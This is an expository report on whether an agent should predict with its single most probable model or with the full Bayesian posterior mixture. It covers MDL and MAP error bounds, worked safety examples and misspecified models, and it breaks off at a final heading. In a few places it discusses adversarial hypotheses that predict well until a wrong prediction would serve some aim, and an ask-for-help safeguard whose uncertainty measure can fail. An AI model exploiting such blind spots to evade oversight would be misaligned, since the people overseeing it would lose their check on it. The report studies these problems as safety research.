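# One most probable model or the full posterior: what the choice means for an agent's safety

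## Predicting with one model or with a weighted average

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of candidate explanations, gives each a degree of belief, and updates those beliefs as data comes in. Probability theory determines how the beliefs change, but not how the learner should use them to make predictions. It can predict as though the explanation it believes most were true, or it can average the predictions of all the explanations, weighting each by its current degree of belief. The difference is often small for a weather forecast, but it can matter a lot for an artificial agent that chooses actions, some of them irreversible, because an agent that uses only the most probable explanation can miss a danger that only the others predict.

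### Hypotheses and their weights

A *hypothesis* here is a complete rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given everything the learner has observed so far. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives two examples. The hypothesis that a coin is fair assigns one half to heads and one half to tails, whatever came before. The hypothesis that a card deck is in a known order assigns probability one to a single card, which depends on the cards already dealt. "The coin lands heads between 50% and 75% of the time" is not a hypothesis in this sense, because it covers many complete rules and gives no definite probability for the next toss. Writers also call a hypothesis a "model" or an "environment". When the learner is an agent, its hypotheses (or *world-models*) also take its actions as input, so they give probabilities for what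 would follow each action it could take.

Before any data arrive, each hypothesis h has a *prior* weight w(h), and the weights sum to one. The *likelihood*, h(x), is the probability that h gave to the data x that in fact arrived. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales so that the results again sum to one:

posterior weight of h = w(h) · h(x) / [sum of w(g) · g(x) over all hypotheses g]

Mitchell's textbook chapter *Bayesian Learning* (1997) works through a medical case. In a population where 0.8% of people have a particular cancer, a lab test is positive for 98% of those who have it and 3% of those who do not. After a positive result, multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood gives 0.008 × 0.98, about 0.0078, for cancer and 0.992 × 0.03, about 0.0298, for no cancer. Rescaled to sum to 1, these values give cancer a posterior probability of 21%. The most probable hypothesis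 is still that the patient does not have cancer, but a doctor who acted on that hypothesis alone would send home a patient with a 21% chance of having it.

Statisticians call the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight the *maximum a posteriori* hypothesis, or MAP. The *single-model rule* finds it and predicts with it alone. The alternative is the *mixture*, also called the Bayes mixture or posterior predictive:

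mixture probability of the next observation = sum over all h of (posterior weight of h) × (probability h gives to that observation)

The same setup appears in work on safe agents. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which concerns an agent without an incentive to seek power, starts with a countable set of world-models, gives each a positive prior weight, and averages them by posterior weight. The resulting mixture has the same form as a single world-model, since it also assigns a probability to every next observation. A planner that works with one model can therefore use the mixture instead. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) relies on this in scaling down AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent, to something a computer can run. The mixture's predictions may not match those of any model in the original set.

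### The shortest description is the most probable hypothesis

Another road to the single-model rule runs through data compression. In the best possible code, a message with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so data that are likely under a hypothesis have a short code for anyone who knows the hypothesis. The recipient has to learn the hypothesis too, which costs some number of bits K(h). The *minimum description length* principle (MDL), in its two-part form, selects the hypothesis for which the total is smallest. Suppose now that the prior weight is w(h) = 2^(−K(h)). Taking logarithms and flipping the sign turns the largest product into the smallest sum:

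the h that maximises w(h) · h(x)
= the h that minimises −log₂ w(h) − log₂ h(x) = K(h) − log₂ h(x)

So MDL and MAP pick the same hypothesis. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) derives this in the other direction. It starts from any prior and defines the complexity of a hypothesis with prior weight w as log₂(1/w), which again makes the MAP choice the MDL choice. Preferring short descriptions is therefore equivalent to using a prior that favours simple hypotheses, with each additional bit of description halving the prior weight.

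MDL weighs a hypothesis's simplicity against its errors by measuring both in bits. In Mitchell's example, the hypotheses are decision trees that classify m cases into k classes. Each misclassified case adds at most log₂ m bits to identify it and log₂ k bits to correct it. With 1,024 cases and two classes, that is 11 bits per mistake, so MDL prefers a tree with three mistakes to one with none if the second tree's description is more than 33 bits longer. This doesn't prove that short hypotheses are true. Mitchell stresses that the equivalence holds only for a code that matches the prior, and that there is no reason to prefer the shortest hypothesis under an arbitrary code.

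Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, distinguish two ways of predicting by MDL. *Static* MDL finds the best hypothesis for the data so far and uses it to predict the next symbol. *Dynamic* MDL appends each possible next symbol to the data in turn, finds the best hypothesis for the extended data, and compares its score with the best score before the extension. The best hypothesis can differ from symbol to symbol, and the resulting numbers usually need rescaling to sum to one. Dynamic MDL comes closer to the mixture, but it needs a new search for every possible symbol, and people seldom use it. Static MDL is very common in machine learning, where an engineer fits one model with some penalty on complexity and then predicts with that model alone. In this report, "single-model rule" means static MDL unless stated otherwise.

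### Three hypotheses and one dangerous action

A toy case in Mitchell's chapter applies directly to safety. An agent is considering an action and has three hypotheses left, with posterior weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The action is certainly safe under the first hypothesis and certainly harmful under each of the other two.

The single-model rule uses only the first hypothesis and gives a zero chance of harm. The mixture adds 0.3 and 0.3 to get 60%. Dynamic MDL takes the best support for "safe", 0.4, and the best support for "harm", 0.3, and rescales them to get a 43% chance of harm. The agent has the same beliefs in all three cases and has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the single-model rule leaves most of those beliefs out of the prediction. Mitchell notes that no method with the same hypotheses and prior classifies new cases correctly more often, on average, than the weighted vote. Over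 a long run of predictions, the gap can become very large.

The example has a second oddity. Suppose someone rewrites the first hypothesis as two hypotheses that make identical predictions and share its weight, 0.2 each. Nothing about the world or the evidence has changed. But the top weight is now 0.3, it belongs to a hypothesis under which the action does harm, and the single-model rule goes from certain safety to certain harm. The mixture stays at 60%, because 0.2 and 0.2 still make 0.4. Other ways of dividing the same beliefs give the following chances of harm:

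| Weights of the hypotheses | Single model (static) | Dynamic MDL | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: 0.4. Harm: 0.3, 0.3 | 0% | 43% | 60% |
| Safe: 0.2, 0.2. Harm: 0.3, 0.3 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Safe: 0.4. Harm: 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Safe: 0.4. Harm: six at 0.1 each | 0% | 20% | 60% |

The last row is the worrying one. A plan often has one way to work but may have many ways to fail, each a separate hypothesis with a modest weight. The single-model rule then overlooks the danger because the probability of failure is split among so many hypotheses.

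An agent can merge exact copies of a hypothesis before it picks the most probable one, but this does not help with hypotheses that differ only in details irrelevant to the decision. Bayes' rule does not supply a test of which details are irrelevant.

Using only the most probable model is a bigger problem when parameters are continuous. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) points out that one can rewrite any model in new coordinates so that any chosen parameter setting becomes the most probable. This is possible because MAP picks the point of highest probability density, and stretching the scale in one region lowers the density there without changing the region's total probability. An average depends only on the totals, so the change of coordinates doesn't affect it. Qiu and colleagues also tried looking for the most probable input-output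 function instead of the most probable parameters. They found that this removes the dependence on coordinates, but it admits degenerate solutions in neural networks and does not necessarily land closer to the posterior average.

Splitting a hypothesis into pieces leaves the mixture's predictions unchanged only if the pieces share the weight of the whole. If a designer instead gives equal weight to whatever categories are listed, changing the list can change the predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter show this with ravens. If an observer records only "black" or "not black" and treats all proportions as equally likely, the first raven has a one in two chance of being black. If the observer records "black", "white" or "coloured" and again treats all proportions as equally likely, the chance falls to one in three. Averaging protects against the effects of redescribing existing beliefs, but it does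 not determine what those beliefs should have been initially.

### Every computable hypothesis at once

Much of the debate about the safety of the two rules assumes an idealised setting that goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 to admit every hypothesis that a computer program can express. The complexity K(h) is the length of the shortest program for h on a fixed universal computer, and the prior weight of h is 2^(−K(h)). Every computable hypothesis therefore has positive weight, and simpler ones have more.

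The same predictor has a second description, equal to the first up to a constant factor. It is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with a given string when its program is an endless sequence of coin flips. Each program of length ℓ that produces the string contributes 2^(−ℓ), so the likely strings are "those with many short explanations", as Troiani and Murfet (2026) write in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. A string can be probable because one short program produces it or because very many longer ones do. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* extends this to hypotheses. If the prior comes from random programs, a hypothesis can get a lot of weight from exponentially many long encodings, with no guarantee that a short one exists.

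Rathmanner and Hutter say that the shortest program's contribution dominates the sum, but this approximation ignores constant factors, which can matter when choosing between that program and the full sum. In the three-hypothesis example, 0.4 and 0.6 differ only by a factor of 1.5. They also note that the universal mixture is itself a member of the class it averages over, once the class includes rules that a program can only approximate from below, so the distinction between one model and an average depends on what counts as a model.

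No computer can run the ideal. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence it never learns by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, so no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg is also sceptical of the larger claims for the approach, and argues that limiting the world to computable processes is a substantive assumption that is hard to assess. The choice of universal computer matters as well. Rathmanner and Hutter, who are advocates of the approach, concede that for any string, however complicated, there is some contrived machine on which its complexity is 1. The setting is useful in safety arguments because the truth is somewhere in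 the class if the world is computable, and both rules have exact definitions.

### Why anyone uses a single model

The main reason to use a single model is that averaging takes a lot of computation. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) notes that a naive mixture requires a pass through the entire set of hypotheses for each new piece of experience. The paper avoids this by using a specially structured class, for which the time grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, but most classes have no such structure. For neural networks, the single-model rule is the default. Qiu and colleagues explain that standard training with a penalty on large parameters is exactly a search for the MAP parameters, and that weight decay, a common penalty, corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Mitchell describes a compromise that takes less computation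 than averaging, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to posterior weight and uses it for the next prediction. In the example above, that agent would predict harm on 60% of its draws.

The other reason is that people can read a single model. Rathmanner and Hutter remark that humans find models satisfying because they like to understand clearly what is happening, although only the predictions matter for making decisions. Safety engineers have a stronger reason to want one explicit model, because they can inspect and test it in a way they can't with a weighted average of millions of models.

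With enough data of the right kind, the choice stops mattering. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves for one setting that if the true theory is among the hypotheses and has positive prior weight (the *realizable* case), the posterior almost surely converges on that theory, which is also the MAP hypothesis from some finite time onward. But the agent gets no signal when that time comes. Its data also test only its predictions about actions it has taken, so they may never show what a new and drastic action would do.

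The safety question is what an agent should do while several hypotheses still fit the data but disagree about whether an action is dangerous. If the agent acts only on the most probable hypothesis, it can ignore a danger even when the hypotheses that predict it together hold most of the posterior weight. Averaging gives every hypothesis some influence on the agent's predictions, including any *adversarial* ones, which predict well until a wrong prediction would serve some aim.

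## How many mistakes each makes when the truth is among the hypotheses

If the truth has positive prior weight, a learner that uses the mixture and one that uses a single model both end up predicting well, but they differ in how many mistakes they can make before then. Most of the results below concern a learner that only watches and predicts, so its mistakes do not change what it sees next.

### Elimination and majority vote

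The difference is easiest to see with deterministic hypotheses, each of which predicts one definite infinite sequence, so a single wrong prediction refutes a hypothesis. As Hutter explains, MDL in this setting learns by elimination. It orders the hypotheses from simplest to most complex, predicts with the first one that still fits the data, and moves on when a prediction fails. If the truth is m-th in this order, MDL can make as many as m − 1 mistakes, one for each hypothesis ahead of the truth, but no more, because the truth never predicts wrongly.

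The mixture learns by something close to a majority vote. In such a vote, the learner predicts whichever of two possible symbols has more prior weight behind it among the hypotheses that still fit the data. If the prediction is wrong, the hypotheses that supported it held at least half of the total remaining weight, W, and all of them drop out. Each mistake therefore cuts W at least in half. W starts at 1 and never falls below w, the prior weight of the truth, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes.

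Suppose hypothesis number i is a run of i 1s followed by 0s forever, the prior weights are proportional to 1/i², and the truth is number 1,000. After the first 1, MDL uses hypothesis 1 and predicts a 0. That fails, so it uses hypothesis 2 and again predicts a 0, and it continues this way until it has made 999 mistakes in a row. The general limit for the majority vote is 20 mistakes here, but it makes only two. The first comes at the start, when hypothesis 1 still holds most of the weight, and the second comes when the first 0 appears.

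### Bounds for probabilistic hypotheses

Most useful hypotheses give probabilities, and one surprising observation does not refute them. The usual measure of error is then the squared gap between the predicted and the true probabilities:

total error = sum over all steps of E[ sum over symbols a of (true probability of a − predicted probability of a)² ]

E is the average over data that the true process generates. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the mixture's total error is at most ln(1/w). For MDL, Poland and Hutter proved bounds proportional to 1/w. The table gives the bounds for a truth that takes 10 bits to describe (w = 1/1,024) and for one that takes 100 bits.

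| Predictor | Bound on total error | 10-bit truth | 100-bit truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ln(1/w) | 6.9 | 69 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled to sum to one | 2/w | 2,048 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Dynamic MDL, not rescaled | 8/w | 8,192 | 1.0 × 10³¹ |
| Static MDL (the single-model rule) | 21/w | 21,504 | 2.7 × 10³¹ |

A hundred bits is only about a dozen letters of text, so any realistic world-model is far longer. The mixture's bound grows in proportion to the length of the true hypothesis's description, while the MDL bounds double with every extra bit. Poland and Hutter themselves consider the 1/w bound too large to be useful in practice when the class of hypotheses is large.

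Because all of these totals are finite, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one, and a gap of any fixed size can occur only a limited number of times. For the mixture, the expected number of steps with a gap larger than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². With a 10-bit truth and a gap of 0.1, this bound is 693 steps. The corresponding bound for static MDL is about 2.2 million steps.

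The bounds extend to other tasks. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) derives the same bound of 21/w for learning a function from examples, whatever the sequence of inputs, though for regression it measures the gap by the Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities. The bounds also apply to decisions. Suppose each prediction leads to a choice with a loss between 0 and 1, and predicting with the true hypothesis would always give zero loss. The learner's total loss is then at most 2 ln(1/w) with the mixture and 42/w with static MDL. For the 10-bit truth, these limits are about 14 and 43,000, respectively.

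Squared error understates one weakness of the single-model rule. Poland and Hutter consider two hypotheses of equal weight, a fair coin and a coin that always lands tails, when the true coin is fair. If the first toss is tails, static MDL switches to the coin that always lands tails and gives heads a probability of zero, though the true probability is one half. The squared error at that step is only 0.5, but the relative entropy, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between true and predicted probability, is infinite, so static MDL has no finite bound in that measure. The mixture gives heads a probability of 1/6 after the same toss. An agent that multiplies the harm of an outcome by its probability would take heads into account at 1/6 but ignore it at zero, however harmful it was.

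### Where the exponential gap comes from

Both proofs start from the same lower bound. Let μ(x) be the probability of the data x under the true hypothesis, M(x) its probability under the mixture, and B(x) the highest prior weight times likelihood of any single hypothesis. Since the truth is in the class, both M(x) and B(x) are at least w · μ(x), where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight.

For the mixture, the squared error at each step is at most the expected logarithm of (true probability ÷ predicted probability). The product of these ratios over time is μ(x)/M(x), so their logarithms add up to ln(μ(x)/M(x)). Since μ(x)/M(x) can't exceed 1/w, the total squared error can't exceed ln(1/w).

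Dynamic MDL predicts symbol a with B(xa)/B(x), where xa is the data followed by a. The same argument yields the same ln(1/w), but these predictions can sum to more than one, and rescaling them adds an error at every step. This error is the amount by which the new scores B(xa) together exceed the old score B(x), divided by B(x). The excesses add up to at most 1 over time, but B(x) can be as small as w · μ(x), so dividing by it puts a factor of 1/w in front of the sum. The total comes to 1/w + ln(1/w), which is less than 2/w.

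Static MDL's predictions differ from those of unrescaled dynamic MDL by a total squared distance of at most 3/w, and unrescaled dynamic MDL's predictions differ from the truth by at most 8/w. The square roots of these bounds add, so static MDL's total squared distance from the truth is at most (√8 + √3)²/w, or about 20.8/w. Poland and Hutter round this up to 21/w.

The gap has the same cause as in the deterministic case. A mixture counts every hypothesis in proportion to its weight from the start, so a large group of wrong hypotheses can mislead it only while the group holds a lot of weight. Under the single-model rule, a wrong hypothesis with very little weight can still determine the whole prediction if it is the most probable one left, and when it fails, another can take its place.

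### A thousand rivals that fail one at a time

Poland and Hutter's Example 8 shows that the factor 1/w is not just an artifact of the proof. The truth is an endless run of ones. There are N − 1 rivals, and rival i predicts ones up to step i − 1 and zeros from step i onward. All N hypotheses have the same prior weight, 1/N.

With N = 1,024 hypotheses, rivals 1 to t − 1 have already failed by step t. Rival t predicts a zero, and every other remaining hypothesis predicts a one. The best score for a zero equals the best score for a one, so dynamic MDL gives each symbol a probability of one half. The squared error is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 at each of the first 1,023 steps, for a total of 511.5. The bound on the mixture's total error is ln 1,024, about 6.9.

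The mixture's total error is about 1.3, which is below its bound. At step t there are 1,025 − t hypotheses left and only one of them predicts a zero, so the mixture gives a zero a probability of 1/(1,025 − t). This probability starts at about 0.1% and reaches one half only at step 1,023, when two hypotheses remain.

The number of mistakes static MDL makes depends on how it breaks ties, since all the surviving hypotheses have equal scores. If the designer gives each rival very slightly more weight than the next, and gives the truth the least weight, the rule always uses the rival that is about to fail. It then predicts a zero with certainty 1,023 times in a row and is wrong every time.

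Example 8 requires that each rival agree with the truth about everything until its one mistake, and that no two rivals make their mistakes at the same step, so that each observation removes only one rival.

### When the large total does little harm

A large total error does not always mean many serious mistakes. In Poland and Hutter's Example 15, the truth is a fair coin and the rivals are N biased coins whose chances of heads are 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. All the hypotheses have equal weight. Static MDL's total error is at least (N − 4)/84. With a million rivals, that means at least about 11,900, while the mixture's total error is at most 13.8.

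The proof is in an earlier paper by Poland and Hutter (2004), *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*. Rival number k is off by 2^(−k−1), so using it adds a squared error of roughly 4^(−k) per toss, but it takes about 4^k tosses to tell it from a fair coin. The two factors cancel, and from the fifth rival on, each rival contributes at least 1/84 to the total. The twentieth rival is off by one part in two million, too little for anyone to notice, and takes about a trillion tosses to rule out. The total depends mostly on how the false hypotheses are arranged and weighted. It stays just as large if the truth has twice the weight of each rival.

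Poland and Hutter therefore call an error "critical" if it stays large for many steps, as in Example 8, and "tolerable" if it shrinks quickly, but not quite quickly enough to keep the sum small. For coin tosses, the error at any one time is always small. If the truth takes K bits to describe, the expected squared error after n tosses is of order K/n, not 2^K/n. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, a later version of the coin paper, adds up these errors over the first n tosses and gets a total of order K ln n. That total keeps growing, but so slowly that it takes an astronomical number of tosses to approach the exponential bound.

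The coin results belong to a longer line of work on independent, identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, in which every observation is a fresh draw from the same source. Barron and Cover showed in 1991 that MDL's predictions converge at a rate of about K/n on such data. *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* sharpens their analysis to give finite-sample bounds for a version of MDL that multiplies the complexity penalty by a factor λ. When the truth is in the class, the key quantity in those bounds is at most (λ/n) · ln(1/w), so the dependence on 1/w is again logarithmic, as it is for the mixture.

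I.i.d. data helps so much because each example tests all the bad rules at once, whereas each observation in Example 8 tests only one. A counting argument shows how many examples are enough. At most 2^k rules have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of cases has a probability of at most e^(−εn) of making no mistakes on n new cases. So the probability that any such rule makes no mistakes is at most 2^k · e^(−εn), which becomes small once n is a little more than k ln 2/ε. For a 100-bit rule, a 1% error rate and 99% confidence, about 7,400 examples are enough. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives this as a general result for MDL, with the number of examples proportional to k/ε.

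Even for coins, the total can be as small as the mixture's with a suitable prior. Poland and Hutter show that it is of order K when hypotheses of equal complexity are not clustered too closely around the truth. This condition holds, for example, when the hypotheses are all the finite binary fractions and each description is at least as long as the fraction itself. For Solomonoff's universal prior, they built a contrived universal computer on which the total for a fair coin is exponentially large, but they left open whether this could also happen on a natural computer.

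Averaging also isn't always the fastest way to learn. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) discusses choosing among a few families of models, each with its own adjustable parameters. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters only lightly, can make predictions converge faster than MDL or Bayesian model selection, by a factor of order log n. But AIC may keep choosing too large a family however much data arrives. Yang proved in 2005 that no method can fully combine AIC's speed with eventually settling on the right family, even by averaging over the families.

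### Which case real data resembles

An agent's observations are not i.i.d., because they depend on one another and on the agent's actions. The coin results therefore do not apply directly, and Example 8 shows that some extra assumption is necessary.

Michael Cohen, lead author of *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argues that ordinary data nevertheless starts out far from the bad case, even for the single-model rule. Suppose an agent's first observation is a paragraph of English. For Example 8 to be a good guide, that observation would have to rule out only one of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth, which is very hard to believe. Cohen expects it to rule out at least half of them. If each observation rules out half of the hypotheses still ahead of the truth, then ruling out N of them takes about log₂ N observations, and the single-model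 rule makes a logarithmic number of mistakes, much as the mixture does.

This seems right for the early stage of learning. Most simple programs are bad models of English, or of anything else in particular, and they fail early and at about the same time. The argument is informal, though, and Cohen is not certain that the logarithmic stage lasts. After a while, the hypotheses still ranked above the truth predict nearly everything correctly. If they then fail at different times, the single-model rule can make a separate mistake for each one, as in Example 8. This could happen if some hypotheses deliberately choose when to err.

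### When the search for the best model is only approximate

The MDL bounds above assume that the learner finds the hypothesis with the best score. Engineers who train large models can't do that, so they stop at a model that scores well. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the guarantee still holds in that case.

The total error depends on how the chosen model's shortfall in code length grows. If its total code length is always within C bits of the best, the total error is finite and at most 336 · 2^C/w. Each additional bit doubles this bound, and Li and colleagues construct cases where the error grows at close to this rate. With C = 10, the bound is about a thousand times larger than with C = 0.

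If the chosen model is only within some percentage of the best, the guarantee fails completely. For example, the best code for n tosses of a fair coin uses about n bits. A model that gives heads a 55% chance uses about 1.007n bits, so it is within a 1% tolerance after a thousand tosses and after a billion. A learner may keep using this model forever, in which case its total error is infinite. Because the permitted slack grows with the data, more data never forces the learner to drop the wrong model. The theorem is about the worst choice the tolerance allows, and a real training method might choose better.

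Li and colleagues also vary the weight λ on the model's own description length. When λ is at least 1, a fixed slack is harmless in the sense just described. When λ is below 1, the same slack can lead to infinite total error, because a learner can copy the observed data into the model's description and still meet the criterion. An engineer who weakens the complexity penalty to get a better fit can therefore lose the guarantee.

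### Predicting the whole future

An agent that plans has to predict beyond the next observation, for example by estimating the chance that a machine will ever overheat. Hutter proved that, for any countable class that contains the truth, MDL's long-range predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The convergence is in *total variation distance*, which is the largest gap between an event's probability under the chosen model and its true probability, over all future events, however remote or complicated. The data need not be independent or stationary, and the hypotheses need not be distinguishable. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem on the merging of opinions implies the same for the mixture.

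For a finite class, the proof follows the ratio Q(x)/P(x) between the probability that a rival Q gives to the data and the probability that the truth P gives. With probability one this ratio settles to a limit:

1. If the limit is zero, Q's code for the data gets longer and longer compared with P's. At some point Q's total description is longer than P's for good, and MDL stops choosing it.
2. If the limit is positive, Q has kept up with the truth over an infinite run of data. An extension of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem shows that Q's predictions about the whole future then merge with P's, so it does no harm if MDL chooses Q.

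After some finite time, every rival that MDL might still choose is of the harmless kind.

An infinite class needs another step, because new and more complex hypotheses could in principle keep ranking first. This is the hardest step in proving that the single-model rule works, and it relies on averaging. Hutter combines all the hypotheses beyond the m-th into one weighted average and shows that the probability of this average beating the truth infinitely often shrinks to zero as m grows. With probability as close to one as desired, MDL therefore ends up choosing from a finite list, and the first argument applies.

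The theorem does not guarantee that MDL ever finds the true model. In a small example from Poland and Hutter, the truth is an endless run of zeros and has prior weight 1/8. A false rival has the other 7/8 and predicts a one at step t with probability 2^(−t). The rival assigns an endless run of zeros a probability of about 0.29, so its score (prior weight times the probability of the data) never falls below 0.25, while the truth's score stays at 0.125. MDL therefore uses the false model forever, yet its predictions still converge to the correct ones. In other cases, MDL can switch between two models forever. With neural networks, the true parameters are not even unique, because, as Poland and Hutter point out, exchanging two hidden units in the same layer leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

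This makes inspecting a single model less useful to engineers, since even unlimited data guarantees only that the model's predictions are right. Its internal account of the world may still be wrong, and may change from one day to the next.

The theorem also does not limit how long convergence takes. Hutter considers two hypotheses, an endless run of ones and a run of n ones followed by zeros, where the second is true and the first is simpler. MDL's predictions about the distant future are wrong until step n, and n can be any number, so no formula that depends only on the prior weights can bound the convergence time. The mixture also converges without an explicit bound when the horizon is infinite.

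A finite horizon of h steps lies in between, and it multiplies both bounds by h. A forecast for the next h steps may be wrong only about the last step, in which case the learner makes h wrong forecasts before it sees the first evidence against its model. Elimination can therefore make up to h · (m − 1) mistakes, and majority vote up to h · log₂(1/w). With the truth 1,000th in line, prior weights proportional to 1/i², and a new forecast each day for the next 365 days, the limits are about 365,000 and 7,500. The ratio between the two limits doesn't depend on h, but under either rule a planner that looks a year ahead can be wrong far more often than one that looks only a day ahead.

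### Why a finite number of mistakes may not be enough

A guarantee of finitely many mistakes is good for a weather forecaster, who can learn from each mistake and eventually stop making them. An agent that can do irreversible things may never reach that stage. Hutter makes this point about the world in general when he explains why he does not assume that the world always recovers from what happens in it: "one inattentive second in a car can have irreversible consequences." The bounds limit the number of mistakes over an unlimited future but not when they happen, so one could come at the first dangerous decision.

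Even the mixture's small total squared error of 6.9 leaves room for three predictions that are almost completely wrong, since the error at any single step is at most 2. It also leaves room for many small errors, which can matter just as much. By the formula above, the mixture's probabilities may be off by more than one percentage point at up to about 69,000 steps. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% and the agent puts it at zero, the squared error is tiny.

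A count of mistakes also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed disasters. In the 1,024 hypotheses of Example 8, let a one stand for an ordinary day and a zero for a disaster that begins if the agent goes to work as usual. Suppose the truth is rival number 500, so the disaster comes on day 500. Static MDL, with the tie-breaking described earlier, predicts a disaster every morning, giving 499 false alarms before it is right on day 500. The majority vote predicts an ordinary day every time, and its only mistake is missing the disaster on day 500.

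If the designer reverses the order of the weights, so that the hypothesis with no disaster comes first, static MDL also misses day 500 and gives disaster a probability of zero. The mixture gives disaster a probability of 1/525, or about 0.2%, that morning in either order, because the weights differ very slightly. An agent that uses the mixture and weighs outcomes by probability would stay at home if the disaster were more than about 525 times as bad as a normal day's work is good, while one that acts on the most likely outcome would go to work.

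## When every hypothesis is wrong or the data has been tampered with

Every bound in the previous section contains w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If no hypothesis in the class is true, w is zero, so ln(1/w) and 21/w are both infinite and the bounds no longer limit anything. Statisticians call such a class *misspecified*, and most classes are. In the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) says that the assumed probabilities almost never match how the data arose. More data generally can't correct a class that leaves out the truth, though it does gradually correct a poor prior.

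Tampering can also make every hypothesis wrong. If all of a learner's hypotheses assume that the data is genuine, they become false when someone starts to forge it.

### The hypothesis closest to the truth

When every hypothesis is wrong, the evidence favours the ones that lose least, on average, by not being the truth. The measure of this loss is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) from the truth P to a hypothesis h:

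D(P, h) = E[ ln( P(x) / h(x) ) ]

E is the average over observations x that the true process generates. The divergence is zero if h gives the true probabilities and positive otherwise. If the observations are independent, each one multiplies the odds of hypothesis g against h by g(x)/h(x), and the logarithm of this factor is D(P, h) − D(P, g) on average. If g has the smaller divergence, this average is positive, so the odds of g grow exponentially with the number of observations.

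Berk proved an early theorem of this kind in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses. This set has one member if the class contains the truth, but otherwise it may have several, and the posterior need not settle on one. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the theory to very large classes in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), showing that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence, at a rate that depends on the size of the class and how much prior weight lies near those hypotheses.

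A hypothesis can be closest in this sense and still be a bad basis for decisions. Suppose an agent records each day whether it rains (a 50% chance) and whether a chemical tank leaks (a 1% chance). Its two hypotheses are a "rain model", which has the right chance of rain but a 0.1% chance of a leak, and a "leak model", which has the right chance of a leak but a 70% chance of rain. The rain model's divergence from the truth is about 0.014 per day and the leak model's is about 0.087, so the posterior moves to the rain model. After 1,000 days the log-odds in its favour average about 73, and the mixture's predictions are practically the same as the rain model's. By then the tank has probably leaked about ten times, yet under either rule the agent still puts the chance of a leak at a tenth of its true value. Rain gives some evidence every day and leaks are rare, so the posterior depends mostly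 on how well each model predicts rain, which doesn't matter for safety.

### A fair coin and two wrong models

Things get stranger when two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, and a learner has two hypotheses with equal prior weight, one with a 0.6 chance of heads and one with a 0.4 chance. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so:

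log-odds for 0.6 = (heads − tails) × ln 1.5 = (heads − tails) × 0.405

After 100 tosses, the gap between heads and tails is typically about 10. With 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, in favour of a hypothesis that is no better than its rival. A gap of at least this size occurs in about 37% of runs. After 10,000 tosses, a typical gap is 100, which gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. These odds are also unstable, because the gap returns to zero about 80 times, on average, during the 10,000 tosses, and the other hypothesis may become the favourite after each return.

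An even average of the two hypotheses, 0.4 and 0.6, gives the true probability of heads, 0.5. The mixture starts at this average but then moves away from it, because Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by how well it predicts the whole sequence, and under each hypothesis the chance of heads is the same on every toss. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.597 and the single-model rule gives 0.6. Under either rule, an agent would pay $55 for a bet that returns $100 on heads, and would lose $5 on average.

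Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, analyse a similar example with hypotheses at 0.2 and 0.8. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, they find that the posterior settles on 0.8, the closer hypothesis, but slowly. After 50 tosses there is still about a 10% chance that it does not yet favour 0.8, which would almost never happen if the true chance were 0.8. This delay is a minor problem with only two hypotheses, but with very many, some bad hypothesis is likely to be ahead by luck at any given time.

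The coin example also shows a weakness in a common safeguard, in which an agent measures its uncertainty by how much its hypotheses disagree and asks for help when they disagree a lot. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, describe a standard measure, which subtracts the average entropy of the hypotheses' predictions from the entropy of the mixture's prediction. They point out that it is meaningful only if the prior and the hypotheses are well specified. For the two coin hypotheses, the measure falls from 0.029 bits at the start to 0.002 bits after 55 heads and 45 tails, even though the agent's prediction has got worse.

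### Classifiers that win by luck

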